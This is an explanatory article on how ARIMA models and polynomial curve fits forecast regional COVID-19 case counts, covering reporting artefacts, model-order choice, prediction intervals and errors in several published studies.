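# Evaluating ARIMA and polynomial forecasts of COVID-19 case counts by region

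## Regional case counts and what a forecast of them predicts

A regional forecast of COVID-19 cases is an estimate of how many cases the health authorities of a county, country or other area will have reported by a future date. From early 2020 researchers published large numbers of these forecasts, many based only on past counts. For these, they fitted a rule or curve to the few dozen daily totals that a country or province had released, then extended it to later dates. Most often they used an ARIMA model, which predicts the next value of a series from its recent values and recent forecast errors, or a polynomial such as a cubic.

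Some forecasts relied on very short series. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, began forecasting the worldwide total at the end of 31 January 2020, using ten observations. They used exponential smoothing, a close relative of ARIMA that extends the recent trend and gives the latest observations the most weight, and posted a new forecast on Twitter every ten days. Public websites also published cruder forecasts. Coviz's *Second-Degree Polynomial Curve Fit #1* gave three projections for each country, from quadratics fitted to its last 30, 7 and 3 days of data.

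### Counts, origins and horizons

Forecasters predict either a region's cumulative case count or its new cases. The cumulative count is all the cases the region has reported up to a date, and it can fall only when someone corrects the records. New cases are those reported in one day or one week. If C(t) is the cumulative count on day t, new cases on that day are C(t) − C(t−1).

The forecast origin is the date of the last observation a forecast may use, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the predicted date. A point forecast is a single number, while an interval forecast (or prediction interval) is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The first forecast by Petropoulos and Makridakis had its origin on 31 January and a horizon of ten days. Its point forecast was 209,000 cumulative cases, and its 90 percent interval ran from about 38,000 to 534,000. The count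 on 10 February was just under 43,000, so the point forecast was nearly five times the actual count. The interval contained the count, but its upper limit was fourteen times its lower limit. A range that wide was likely to contain the count and is not much use to a hospital planner.

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that collected forecasts from more than 90 teams in one format. The project defined weekly new cases as the difference between the cumulative counts on two successive Saturdays. A "1 week ahead" forecast for the week ending 17 October 2020 could be submitted on Tuesday 6 October, eleven days before the week ended, or on Monday 12 October, five days before, so the label does not give the exact lead time. For cases, teams could give a point forecast and up to seven quantiles. The outcome should be at or below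 the 0.9 quantile with 90 percent probability, so the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles together make a 95 percent interval.

A forecast's percentage error also depends on whether it is calculated on cumulative or new cases. In their third round, with an origin of 20 February, Petropoulos and Makridakis predicted 83,000 cumulative cases for 1 March. The outcome was 88,000, an error of 6.2 percent. But about 75,000 of those cases had already been reported by 20 February. The forecast allowed for fewer than 8,000 new cases and there were some 13,000, so its error on new cases was around 40 percent.

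### Exponential growth

While each infected person infects more than one other on average, and nothing else changes, cases grow exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage a day. At 20 percent a day, 100 cases become 120, then 144, then 173, then 207, so the count doubles in about four days (ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8). After ten days the count is about six times its starting value, and after thirty days about 237 times.

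Small differences in the assumed growth rate produce very large differences in the forecast. At 10 percent a day, 100 cases grow to about 260 in ten days, compared with 620 at 20 percent. By day thirty the two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly fourteen. A forecaster with ten observations cannot estimate the rate precisely, and the rate changes when people change their behaviour. Petropoulos and Makridakis gave a change in the growth rate as one explanation for the error in their first forecast, which extended January's growth through a period in which China restricted travel and opened two new hospitals in Wuhan. Their other explanation was that the case counts were too low.

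Plotted over time, a cumulative count usually looks smooth and new cases look jagged, even though both come from the same reports. Suppose a region has 100,000 cases, normally adds 2,000 a day, and reports only 1,000 one Sunday. New cases have halved, but the cumulative count is 101,000 instead of 102,000, a difference of about one percent that would be hard to see on a chart. Each cumulative value also includes all earlier cases, so a curve that passes close to forty successive points has matched far fewer than forty independent observations. For both reasons, it is easy to fit a cumulative series closely.

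### What moves the count besides infections

A reported case is a person whom a health authority has counted under the case definition in force at the time, usually because of a positive laboratory test. Most people who are counted develop symptoms after infection, then get tested and receive a result before their case appears in a published report. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated that cases in China up to 20 February 2020 were reported an average of 8.6 days after first symptoms. They assumed a mean of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms, so a day's count there described infections from about two weeks earlier.

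The most obvious way for case counts to change without a change in infections is through testing capacity. Tsang and colleagues point to the United States, where laboratories went from testing fewer than 300 people a day in late February 2020 to more than 10,000 a day in early March, and the case total rose sharply. Some of that rise came from spread and some from more testing, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed from the case counts alone.

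Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, found a 7.0-day cycle in U.S. daily cases. To find the cause, they compared New York City's daily tests and daily positive results, each divided by its seven-day average to remove the trend. The two had a correlation of 0.96, and the share of tests that came back positive had no clear weekly cycle. Other researchers had proposed that people infect each other more at weekends. Bergman and colleagues could not rule this out, but any such effect was too weak to detect in their data. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, looked at 200 countries and found that the strongest shared pattern was under-reporting on Saturday and Sunday. Their best evidence on the cause comes from British deaths,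 which had a weekly cycle when counted by date of reporting but not by date of death.

Authorities also publish case counts late and correct earlier ones. Simpson, Lauren and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects*, examined the record of Middlesex County, Massachusetts. The record has three days with negative new case counts, the lowest being −69. One was 3 September 2020, when the state stopped counting people who had only a positive antibody test and so removed 8,051 past cases statewide. The record also shows zero new cases on public holidays, and on every weekend from July 2021, because the state published no data on those days.

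The most dramatic artefact came from a change in case definition in China in February 2020. Laboratories in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, could not test everyone who was ill, so the authorities began to count suspected patients whose chest images showed pneumonia, even without a positive test. According to China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, they did this so that these patients would be treated as confirmed cases without delay. Hubei then reported 14,840 new cases in one day, of which 13,332 were "clinically diagnosed" in this way. The World Health Organization (WHO) left these out for the time being, so its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February gives 1,820 new cases for China, a tenth fewer than the 2,022 of the day before. Including them gives more than 15,000, over seven times the previous day's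 figure. A day later, WHO gave Hubei's cumulative count as 36,602 laboratory-confirmed cases and a further 15,384 clinically diagnosed ones. The new category lasted about a week, according to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*.

An artefact like this can make a forecast look more accurate as well as less. Petropoulos and Makridakis made their second forecast on 10 February, before the change, and it was only 7.7 percent too high on 20 February. Their data included the clinically diagnosed cases. Without some 15,000 of those cases, the forecast would have been about a third too high. That is a rough upper figure, since some of those patients would presumably have tested positive by then.

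February's change to China's case definition was one of several. Tsang and colleagues counted seven versions between 15 January and 3 March 2020, and they estimated that three of the transitions multiplied the share of infections counted as cases by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. If the broadest version had applied throughout, with enough tests, China would have had about 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508. For a forecast, the effect on growth matters more. Before Wuhan locked down on 23 January, cases outside Hubei seemed to double every 3.6 days, but the doubling time was 7.0 days after accounting for the changing definitions. These figures come from a simple model that assumes steady growth up to the lockdown and the same effect of each definition in every region, so the exact multipliers are uncertain, though the direction of the bias is clear.

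A forecast of reported cases predicts the reported count, including its artefacts, so if the case definition had kept widening at the same pace, extending the faster growth would have been correct. But a forecaster cannot tell from a case series when an authority will next change its rules for counting cases.

### The Johns Hopkins data

Most forecasters took their counts from the Center for Systems Science and Engineering at Johns Hopkins University. *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling* reports that the center's online map started with a single Chinese website as its source. Within a few months, by July 2020, the team was drawing on over 3,500 places and still had to check sources by hand. It posted the data on GitHub, where anyone could download them.

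The Johns Hopkins files hold cumulative counts, and users subtracted successive totals to get new cases, which sometimes gave negative daily counts. For deaths, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that the Johns Hopkins team moved some large backlogs back to the correct dates but left others where they were first recorded. The published history therefore changed, which complicates any later check of a forecast. Users also made their own corrections, so two studies of "the Johns Hopkins data" may not have fitted quite the same numbers. Simpson and colleagues set each negative day to zero and subtracted single cases from other days to compensate, whereas Gallagher and colleagues dropped negative days altogether. *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line* replaced the second of any two identical successive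 totals with the average of its neighbours.

Johns Hopkins University stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023, according to the notice in its *COVID-19* repository. Our World in Data (2023), a widely used source of charts, replaced its whole series with WHO's figures the same week.

### From county to continent

A region in this literature can be anything from a county to the whole world. The American hub accepted case forecasts for the nation, the states and more than 3,000 counties. Forecasts were weaker for small areas, where chance has a larger relative effect on the counts. If cases occurred independently, a day with 10,000 expected cases would typically vary by about 100 either way, or one percent, while a day with 10 expected cases would vary by about 3, or thirty percent. Real cases come in clusters, so the true scatter is larger. Bergman and colleagues found a looser match between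 tests and cases in Los Angeles than in New York (0.83 against 0.96) and attributed it to the lower case numbers in Los Angeles early on. Some counts are too small to forecast at all. WHO's table for 13 February 2020 lists 34,874 cases in Hubei but only one in Xizang (Tibet), which is not enough to fit a growth rate.

Adding regions together smooths the case counts but can hide differences between their epidemics. In late February 2020 the world total combined a slowing epidemic in China with others that were taking off in South Korea, Iran and Italy, so a single curve fitted to the total described neither trend. In March, Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast mainland China and the rest of the world separately and then added the results. The total hardly changed (207,000 against 210,000), but the estimated uncertainty was considerably lower, possibly, they thought, because the growth outside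 China was so recent.

### Statistical and mechanistic models

ARIMA models and polynomial fits are statistical models, which describe the series of counts without representing the process that produced it. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, compare the approach to guessing the next number in a sequence from its pattern. Mechanistic models represent infection and recovery. The simplest kind, which the Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) explains for economists, sorts a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people and moves them from one group to the next at rates the modeller estimates. Growth in such a model stops as susceptible people run out, and a modeller can lower the infection rate to see what a lockdown might do, which is not possible with a polynomial. Holmdahl and Buckee therefore regard statistical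 models as suited to short horizons and poorly suited to predicting when an epidemic will peak or return, and they warn that any model fitted to confirmed cases, of either kind, is unlikely to be reliable. Many models mix the two approaches, and including a mechanism does not guarantee accuracy. The Cleveland Fed compared a curve-fitting model from the University of Washington with a mechanistic one from Ohio State University, and both missed the second wave of 2020.

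## How an ARIMA model forecasts a case series

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model forecasts cases by turning past counts into a series of changes, called differencing, then predicting the next change and adding it to the last count. In the notation ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values in the equation, d the number of rounds of differencing, and q the number of past errors. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the standard way of building these models in a 1970 textbook.

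### Differencing

Differencing replaces a series with the changes between successive values. One round turns a cumulative count into new cases, and another turns new cases into the daily change in new cases. Forecasters do this because a cumulative count in a growing epidemic keeps rising, while the rest of the method assumes a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. According to the University of New Mexico's *ARIMA models*, a stationary series looks roughly horizontal on a chart, varies by a constant amount and has no pattern that is predictable in the long term.

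Most studies of cumulative counts difference the series once or twice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea*, found that differencing once gave forecasts that gradually fell or went negative, which a cumulative count cannot do. They differenced twice in every model. The series also looked stationary in their charts only after the second differencing, but they chose d partly by looking at the forecasts.

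### Autoregressive and moving-average terms

Write w(t) for the value on day t after differencing. The full equation is:

w(t) = c + φ₁w(t−1) + … + φₚw(t−p) + e(t) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q)

Software estimates the coefficients φ and θ from the data. The constant c is optional. The error e(t) is the part of day t's value that the model does not predict from earlier days. The model treats these errors as independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Some programs put minus signs in front of the θ terms, as Lee and colleagues do, so a published θ may have the opposite sign from the one used here.

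The autoregressive terms, those with φ, carry part of recent values forward. If w is the number of new cases, c is zero and φ₁ is 0.9, then with 300 new cases today, the forecast is 270 for tomorrow and 243 for the day after.

The moving-average terms, those with θ, correct for recent misses. Take again the region whose new cases drop from 2,000 to 1,000 one Sunday. A forecaster who had predicted 2,000 has an error of −1,000. A random walk, which carries the last value forward, gives 1,000 for Monday. ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ₁ = −0.8 adds back 0.8 of the miss and gives 1,800. (This particular model is the same thing as simple exponential smoothing.)

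To forecast more than one day ahead, the forecaster sets future errors to zero, uses forecasts in place of values not yet observed, and undoes the differencing by adding the predicted changes to the last count. Published equations sometimes omit this last step. Tandon, Ranjan and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, fitted an ARIMA(2,2,2) model to India's cumulative count and printed an equation in terms of the counts, although the coefficients only make sense for second differences.

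### The seven-day version

A seasonal ARIMA model adds terms at multiples of a fixed period, which is seven days for daily case counts, and is written ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)₇. Setting D to 1 subtracts the count a week earlier from each day's count, while P and Q are the numbers of past values and past errors used at lags of 7, 14 and so on. ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₇ repeats last week's counts. ARIMA(0,1,0)(0,1,0)₇ predicts Monday's count by adding the change between the two most recent Sundays to last Monday's count.

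Many regional studies leave out the seasonal terms and rely on ordinary ones instead. Shoko and Njuho (2022), in *ARIMA Model in Predicting of COVID-19 Epidemic for the Southern Africa Region*, forecast new cases per million people for the sixteen countries of the Southern African Development Community with an ARIMA(11,1,9), which has twenty coefficients and no seasonal terms. Its two highest forecasts, 5,748 and 5,224, are still seven days apart, as are its two lowest, 851 and 616. Aboagye and Nadarajah (2026), in *Short-term forecasting and impact analysis of COVID-19 and the stock market*, decided against a seasonal model for Morocco because its extra parameters might overfit, but then chose ARIMA(5,2,7), which has twelve coefficients. A single seasonal coefficient could probably have replaced several of them.

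### Choosing the orders

Forecasters usually choose d with a stationarity test. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test assumes that the series needs differencing, so a small p-value is evidence that it is stationary, whereas the KPSS test assumes that the series is stationary, so a small p-value is evidence that it is not. Shoko and Njuho got p = 0.01 from both tests on their original series, so the results conflicted. The results agreed after one round of differencing, and Shoko and Njuho chose d = 1. Aboagye and Nadarajah took logarithms and differenced twice before running the tests, and both results favoured stationarity. A series that was already stationary after one round would also pass, so their result does not show that the second round was necessary.

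The traditional way to choose p and q is to examine two plots. Each bar in the autocorrelation plot shows how strongly values a given number of days apart move together. The partial autocorrelation plot shows the same relationship after removing the influence of the days in between. If the partial plot has a few significant spikes and the ordinary one fades gradually, the number of spikes gives p. If the pattern is reversed, the number of spikes in the ordinary plot gives q. If both fade gradually, the series needs both kinds of term, and the plots do not show how many of each.

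Information criteria give each candidate model a score. If L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k the number of estimated parameters and n the number of observations, then AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, with lower values better. Both penalise each extra parameter. In-sample error measures do not, so choosing by them tends to favour large models. Lee and colleagues compared 36 models for each of 19 stretches of Korean data, ranked them by in-sample error, and mostly selected models with five moving-average terms, the most they had allowed.

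AIC and BIC scores are comparable only between models of the same data, and differencing or taking logarithms changes the data. Aboagye and Nadarajah cite their AIC values below −2,000 as a sign of better fit than an earlier Moroccan study with values above 3,000, but their values come from logarithms, and a change of scale alone can move an AIC by thousands. They also state that BIC is more reliable when AIC values are close. Their chosen ARIMA(5,2,7) had an AIC only 1.6 better than that of ARIMA(4,2,7) and a BIC 3.1 worse, so by their own rule they should have picked the smaller model.

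Hyndman and Khandakar's *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* describes an R package whose auto.arima function chooses d by testing and then searches nearby values of p and q for the best information criterion. The textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R* lists seven steps for building a model, of which this search covers only the third to the fifth. The analyst still has to plot and transform the data beforehand and check the residuals afterwards. Shoko and Njuho's automatic search gave ARIMA(4,1,4), but they replaced it with ARIMA(11,1,11) because that had a lower in-sample error. They then switched to ARIMA(11,1,9) after a comparison on the first 498 days. The errors for ARIMA(11,1,11) in that comparison are identical to those they had reported for all 515 days, so they seem to have compared fits to two different periods. Duke University's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* give a rule of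 thumb that p and q together rarely need to exceed three.

### Orders from 22 days of data

Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues published an early ARIMA forecast, *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, in February 2020. They used 22 daily totals from Johns Hopkins, from 20 January to 10 February, and chose the model orders with an ADF test and autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation plots. In the text they select ARIMA(1,0,4) for the cumulative count and ARIMA(1,0,3) for new cases, but a table lists ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA(1,0,4) instead. The discrepancy matters because d = 0 treats the cumulative count as varying around a fixed average.

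Twenty-two observations are few for choosing the order of an ARIMA model. The standard error of an autocorrelation is roughly 1/√n, or 0.21 here, so estimates smaller than about 0.42 in size can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level. A real autocorrelation of 0.3 would usually go unnoticed. ARIMA(1,0,4) has five coefficients, plus a mean and an error variance, so seven parameters must be estimated from the 22 observations.

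The forecasts cover two days. The model for cumulative cases forecasts 43,600 on 11 February and 45,151 on 12 February, which implies 1,552 new cases on the 12th. The separate model for new cases forecasts 2,418 for that day, over 50 percent more. Benvenuto and colleagues concluded that the spread seemed to be slightly decreasing and that cases should reach a plateau if the virus did not mutate, although their forecast of new cases rises from the first day to the second.

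### What the residual test shows

Once a model is fitted, its residuals (the errors left over on the data used for fitting) should have no pattern. The usual check is the Ljung-Box test. If r(k) is the autocorrelation of the residuals at lag k, the test computes

Q = n(n+2) × [r(1)²/(n−1) + r(2)²/(n−2) + … + r(s)²/(n−s)]

for the first s lags. A large Q, and hence a small p-value, means that the residuals still contain a pattern that more terms might capture. To get the p-value right the analyst has to compare Q with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are s minus the number of φ and θ coefficients, because a model with many coefficients has already absorbed much of the autocorrelation.

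Three of the regional studies made errors with this test. Tandon and colleagues wrote that all their p-values exceeded 0.05, but their table shows 0.009 at lag 12. Aboagye and Nadarajah reported Q = 7.50 on 2 degrees of freedom with a p-value of 0.91. The correct p-value is 0.02. Their figure matches 14 degrees of freedom, so they had not subtracted the twelve coefficients. Their other three lags still pass after correction. Shoko and Njuho tested ARIMA(11,1,11) with 20 degrees of freedom and reported p = 0.9973. The model has 22 coefficients, so if 20 is the number of lags, the correct degrees of freedom would be minus two and there is no valid test.

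Even a correct pass is weak evidence for a model, because it means only that the test found no leftover linear pattern in the past data, and several rival models usually pass. With 20 or 30 observations, the test will detect only strong patterns. A pass also doesn't show whether the epidemic will keep behaving as it did, which is what forecasters care about most.

### Four numbers, three forecasts

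If a region's cumulative counts on four successive days are 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728, it has 200, 240 and 288 new cases on the last three days, and its cumulative count grows by 20 percent a day.

ARIMA(0,2,0) has no coefficients. It forecasts that each daily change will equal the last observed one, so it adds 288 every day and reaches 1,728 + 7 × 288 = 3,744 after a week.

A random walk with drift on the logarithms of the counts is an ARIMA(0,1,0) model with a constant. The logarithms here are 6.908, 7.090, 7.272 and 7.455, so each step is about 0.182. Adding seven more steps to the last value and converting back to a count gives a forecast of about 6,192. Equal steps in logarithms are equal percentage changes in counts, so this model continues the 20 percent growth.

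An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with no constant and a coefficient of 0.9 forecasts each day's new cases as 90 percent of the previous day's. If the cumulative count is 1,728 and the last observed day added 288 cases, the model forecasts 259 new cases the next day, then 233, then 210. These future increments sum to 288 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 2,592, so the forecast cumulative count never passes 4,320.

| Model | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 14 days | Eventually |
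|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 2,016 | 3,744 | 5,760 | straight line, 288 a day |
| Random walk with drift on logarithms | 2,074 | 6,192 | 22,186 | 20 percent a day without limit |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), coefficient 0.9 | 1,987 | 3,080 | 3,727 | levels off at 4,320 |

The forecasts for the next day are within 5 percent of each other, but after two weeks the largest is six times the smallest. The plateau comes from the model, since new cases rose every day in the data. Without constraints, the fitted coefficient would be 1.2, because each increment is 1.2 times the one before. Standard software only allows values below 1, because the differenced series has to be stationary. Every allowed value therefore produces a plateau, with a height of 2,880 for a coefficient of 0.8, 7,200 for 0.95 and 30,240 for 0.99.

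According to R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, the long-run shape of an ARIMA forecast depends on the constant and d, whatever p and q are. Without a constant, the forecast levels off if d = 1 and follows a straight line if d = 2. With a constant, it returns to the average of the data if d = 0, follows a straight line if d = 1, and follows a quadratic if d = 2, the same shape as a second-degree polynomial. In a seasonal model, d + D takes the place of d.

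The shape of a long forecast often depends more on the model's order than on the data. Tandon and colleagues' forecast for India, with d = 2 and no constant, settles into a straight line rising by about 1,044 cases a day, with daily growth falling from 8 percent to 3.5 percent by early May. They described it as an exponential increase, which such a model cannot produce. *Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries* used data up to 10 July 2020 and chose the orders with the lowest percentage error, which were ARIMA(1,1,0) for the United States, ARIMA(0,2,0) for India and ARIMA(1,0,3) for Bulgaria. Unless the American model had a constant, its long-run forecast is a plateau, while India's is a straight line and Bulgaria's returns towards an average. Small differences in percentage error are a poor reason to believe that the three epidemics would end so differently.

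### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

For a random walk, the count after h days is today's count plus h independent errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the forecast variance is h times the error variance σ², and the width of the prediction interval grows with the square root of h.

In ARIMA(0,2,0) an error does more damage because it changes the slope. Suppose tomorrow brings 50 more new cases than expected. The model then expects 50 more on every later day too, so after seven days that one surprise has added 7 × 50 = 350 to the cumulative count. The next day's surprise counts six times, and so on down to the last, which counts once. The forecast variance is therefore

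σ² × (1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ² × h(h+1)(2h+1)/6

After seven days, the forecast error variance is 140σ² for the ARIMA(0,2,0) model and 7σ² for the random walk. The ARIMA(0,2,0) forecast interval is then 11.8 times as wide as on day one, and the random walk's is 2.6 times as wide. After fourteen days, the factors are 31.9 and 3.7.

Both formulas are special cases of the one Hitchcock gives for all ARIMA models in *STAT 520*. The variance is σ² times the sum of the squares of h weights, where each weight is the effect of a single error on the series a given number of days later. Autoregressive and moving-average terms change these weights. In Lee and colleagues' ARIMA(3,2,5) forecast for Korea, the 95 percent interval grew from about 104 cases either side on the first day to 3,005 on the fourteenth. This 29-fold increase is close to what the plain twice-differenced model would give. The interval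 for India's ARIMA(2,2,2) widened 28-fold in twenty days, compared with 54-fold for ARIMA(0,2,0). Benvenuto and colleagues' interval for the cumulative count was 2.45 times as wide on the second day as on the first, which is closer to the 2.24 of ARIMA(0,2,0) than to the random walk's 1.41. This weakly suggests that the twice-differenced model in their table produced the numbers.

### What the intervals leave out

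With the four numbers above, ARIMA(0,2,0) would have made two one-day errors, 40 and 48, which imply a σ of about 44 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 2,720 to 4,770 after seven days. If the region keeps growing at 20 percent a day, as it has so far, the count will be 6,192, far above the interval. The formula for the interval assumes the model is right, so it does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

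The prediction interval also usually leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients. O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, a chapter from Box and Jenkins's textbook, treats the model as known exactly and adds that estimation errors will not seriously affect the forecasts unless there are few data points, and there were very few in February 2020. The choice of p, d and q is another source of error. Software leaves it out because there is no easy way to calculate it for all but the simplest methods, according to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016). Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95 percent intervals for exponential smoothing models contained between 71 and 87 percent of outcomes.

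The process that generates the counts can also change. Benvenuto and colleagues' forecast ended on 12 February, with an upper limit of 48,218 cumulative cases for that day. Hubei changed its case definition within about a day, and no estimate of σ from the previous three weeks could have allowed for the jump. Aboagye and Nadarajah acknowledge this problem. Their intervals assume roughly normal errors with constant variance, and they warn that a sudden shift would make the true uncertainty larger. They forecast only three days ahead because anything longer was mostly extrapolation.

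### Negative cases and logarithms

The constant-variance assumption causes visible trouble in models of raw counts. Shoko and Njuho's ARIMA(11,1,9) forecast for the first day was 1,404 new cases per million, with a 95 percent interval from −583 to 3,391. Nine of the fifteen daily intervals have a negative lower limit, and so do three of the 80 percent intervals. (The rates themselves are implausibly high for a whole region, probably because they add together the rates of individual countries.)

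The negative limits arise because the interval extends 1,987 either side of the forecast, which corresponds to a σ of about 1,014. The software estimated σ from all 498 days, including spikes as high as 18,664, and applied it to quiet and busy days alike. But half of all days had 251 cases per million or fewer. An error band of nearly 2,000 is far too wide for those days and may well be too narrow in a surge.

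Taking logarithms first deals with much of this. Errors become percentages, so the interval widens as counts rise, and its lower limit cannot go below zero. Suppose the daily growth rate in the four-number example has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. After seven days the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.1 × √7 = 0.26, and the 95 percent interval around 6,192 runs from about 3,700 to 10,400, extending much further above the forecast than below it. After converting back to counts, the central forecast is a median, and the mean is somewhat higher.

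Modelling the logarithm of a cumulative count does not stop the forecast interval from including totals below the current one. With the same figures, the interval for the first day starts at about 1,705, although the region has already reported 1,728 cases. Benvenuto and colleagues' lower limit for the cumulative count has a similar flaw. It drops from 42,348 on 11 February to 42,085 on 12 February, which makes sense only if the total could fall. A forecaster can avoid this by modelling the logarithm of new cases and adding up the results. But zero has no logarithm, so for a place like Middlesex County, with its weekend zeros, the forecaster first has to add a small number to each count or combine the days into weeks.

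## How a polynomial curve fit forecasts a case series

A polynomial fit describes a case series as one curve over time. The forecaster numbers the days, finds the polynomial of a chosen degree that passes closest to all the counts, and extends it past the last observation to get the forecast. The curve need not pass through the latest count, whereas an ARIMA forecast builds on it.

### Fitting the curve

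If t is the day number, a polynomial of degree d is

y(t) = w₀ + w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_d t^d

Degree 1 gives a straight line, degree 2 a quadratic, degree 3 a cubic and degree 4 a quartic. The coefficients w are fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the counts. As Fund explains to students in *Predicting the course of COVID with a "cubic model"*, this is ordinary linear regression with the powers of t as inputs. It has one exact solution, which any spreadsheet can find.

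Choosing the degree is harder. As with ARIMA orders, a larger model always fits the sample at least as well, because every quadratic is also a cubic with w₃ = 0. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n observations. The blog post *What were they thinking* (Just the Social Facts, 2020) describes the usual procedure as starting with a low degree and adding powers as long as the newest one is statistically significant. It suggests that starting high and removing powers is probably better.

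Both procedures rely on a test that assumes each day's deviation from the curve is independent of the previous day's. Cumulative totals violate this assumption because each total includes all the earlier cases, so the test will tend to accept too many powers. Neither procedure checks the curve against data from after the fitted period.

### Why the highest power takes over

When t doubles, the t term doubles, the t² term grows fourfold and the t³ term eightfold. The coefficients are fitted by least squares to the observed counts, so the terms can offset one another over those days. Beyond the last observed day, no data constrain the terms, and the one with the highest power soon outgrows the rest. The forecast then rises without limit if that term's coefficient is positive and falls below zero if it is negative.

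Suppose a region reports 100, 200, 280 and 340 new cases on four successive days, counting the first as day 0. The polynomial through all four points is the quadratic

y(t) = 100 + 110t − 10t²

It peaks between days 5 and 6 at about 400 cases, then falls, and on day 12 it gives −20. Now suppose that the last count was 350 instead of 340, a difference that one late laboratory report could produce. The quadratic no longer fits exactly, and the polynomial through the four points is the cubic

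y(t) = 100 + 113.3t − 15t² + 1.67t³

A polynomial fit forecasts cases by extending the fitted curve past the last count. For example, a cubic through counts of 100, 200, 280 and 350 on days 0 to 3 forecasts 2,180 cases on day 12 and never peaks. On day 3 its linear, quadratic and cubic terms are 340, −135 and 45, so the cubic term is the smallest in magnitude. On day 12 they are 1,360, −2,160 and 2,880, so the cubic term is the largest. Each extra case on day 3 raises the forecast for day 12 by 220, so a count of 330 instead of 350 would give a forecast of −2,220.

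Fitting a cubic to four points is an extreme case, because a cubic has four coefficients and so passes exactly through all four points, including their noise. If the forecaster fits the cubic to 40 daily counts, one extra case on the last day changes the forecast for nine days later by only 1.2 cases. The forecast becomes sensitive to noise again at longer horizons and with higher-degree polynomials. The table gives the standard error of the extended curve after 40 daily observations, in multiples of the day-to-day scatter σ.

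| Degree | 9 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (line) | 0.4σ | 0.7σ |
| 2 (quadratic) | 1.0σ | 3.2σ |
| 3 (cubic) | 2.4σ | 15σ |
| 4 (quartic) | 5.7σ | 69σ |

If counts scatter by 100 cases around the curve, a quartic's forecast a month ahead is uncertain by nearly 7,000 cases. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the scatter is independent and that the epidemic follows a quartic.

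Several forecasters nevertheless published forecasts based on such curves. Fund cites Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor at Tel Aviv University, who predicted that cases would go to zero in May 2020 and supported this with a degree-6 polynomial. In India, Times Now News published forecasts from a quadratic and a cubic with claimed accuracies of over 94 and 98 percent. All three curves appeared to fit the data well, but their forecasts were very wrong.

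### Differencing and polynomials

ARIMA models are related to polynomials through differencing, which lowers a polynomial's degree by one. The change in t² from one day to the next is 2t − 1, a straight line, and the change in a straight line is constant. Differencing d times therefore reduces any polynomial of degree d − 1 to zero. For example, the counts 100, 200, 280 and 340 follow a quadratic. Their first differences are 100, 80 and 60, their second differences are −20 and −20, and their third difference is 0.

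The long-range forecasts of an ARIMA(0,d,q) model without a constant also follow a polynomial. Once the horizon is longer than q days, the model forecasts zero for the differenced series, and only polynomials of degree d − 1 or lower have d-th differences that are all zero. A twice-differenced model's forecast therefore ends in a straight line, and an ARIMA(0,3,q) forecast ends in a quadratic.

Least squares and ARIMA differ in which observations determine the polynomial. Least squares fits one curve to the whole series and gives every day the same weight. ARIMA(0,d,0) draws its polynomial through the last d observations only, and moving-average terms bring in earlier days with weights that usually fade. With or without those terms, ARIMA updates its curve when a new count arrives, so its forecast begins near the current level, whereas an old least-squares fit can drift well away from it.

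High-degree forecasts remain unstable even after re-anchoring. For the same four counts, ARIMA(0,2,0) forecasts 880 cases on day 12 if the last count is 340 and 980 if it is 350. ARIMA(0,3,0) forecasts −20 and 530 for the same two last counts. ARIMA(0,4,0) would reproduce the cubic through all four points, including its forecast of 2,180. Most case studies difference the series at most twice, which is one reason their ARIMA forecasts are rarely as far off as a cubic's.

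Díaz-Narváez, San-Martín-Roldán and colleagues (2020), in *Which curve provides the best explanation of the growth*, compared the two approaches on Chile's cumulative count up to 5 May 2020. They fitted a quadratic, an exponential curve and two kinds of exponential smoothing, and chose double exponential smoothing, which is equivalent to ARIMA(0,2,2), because it had the smallest in-sample errors. The comparison favoured this method because its errors came from one-day-ahead forecasts updated with each day's count, while the quadratic had to fit the whole series with a single curve.

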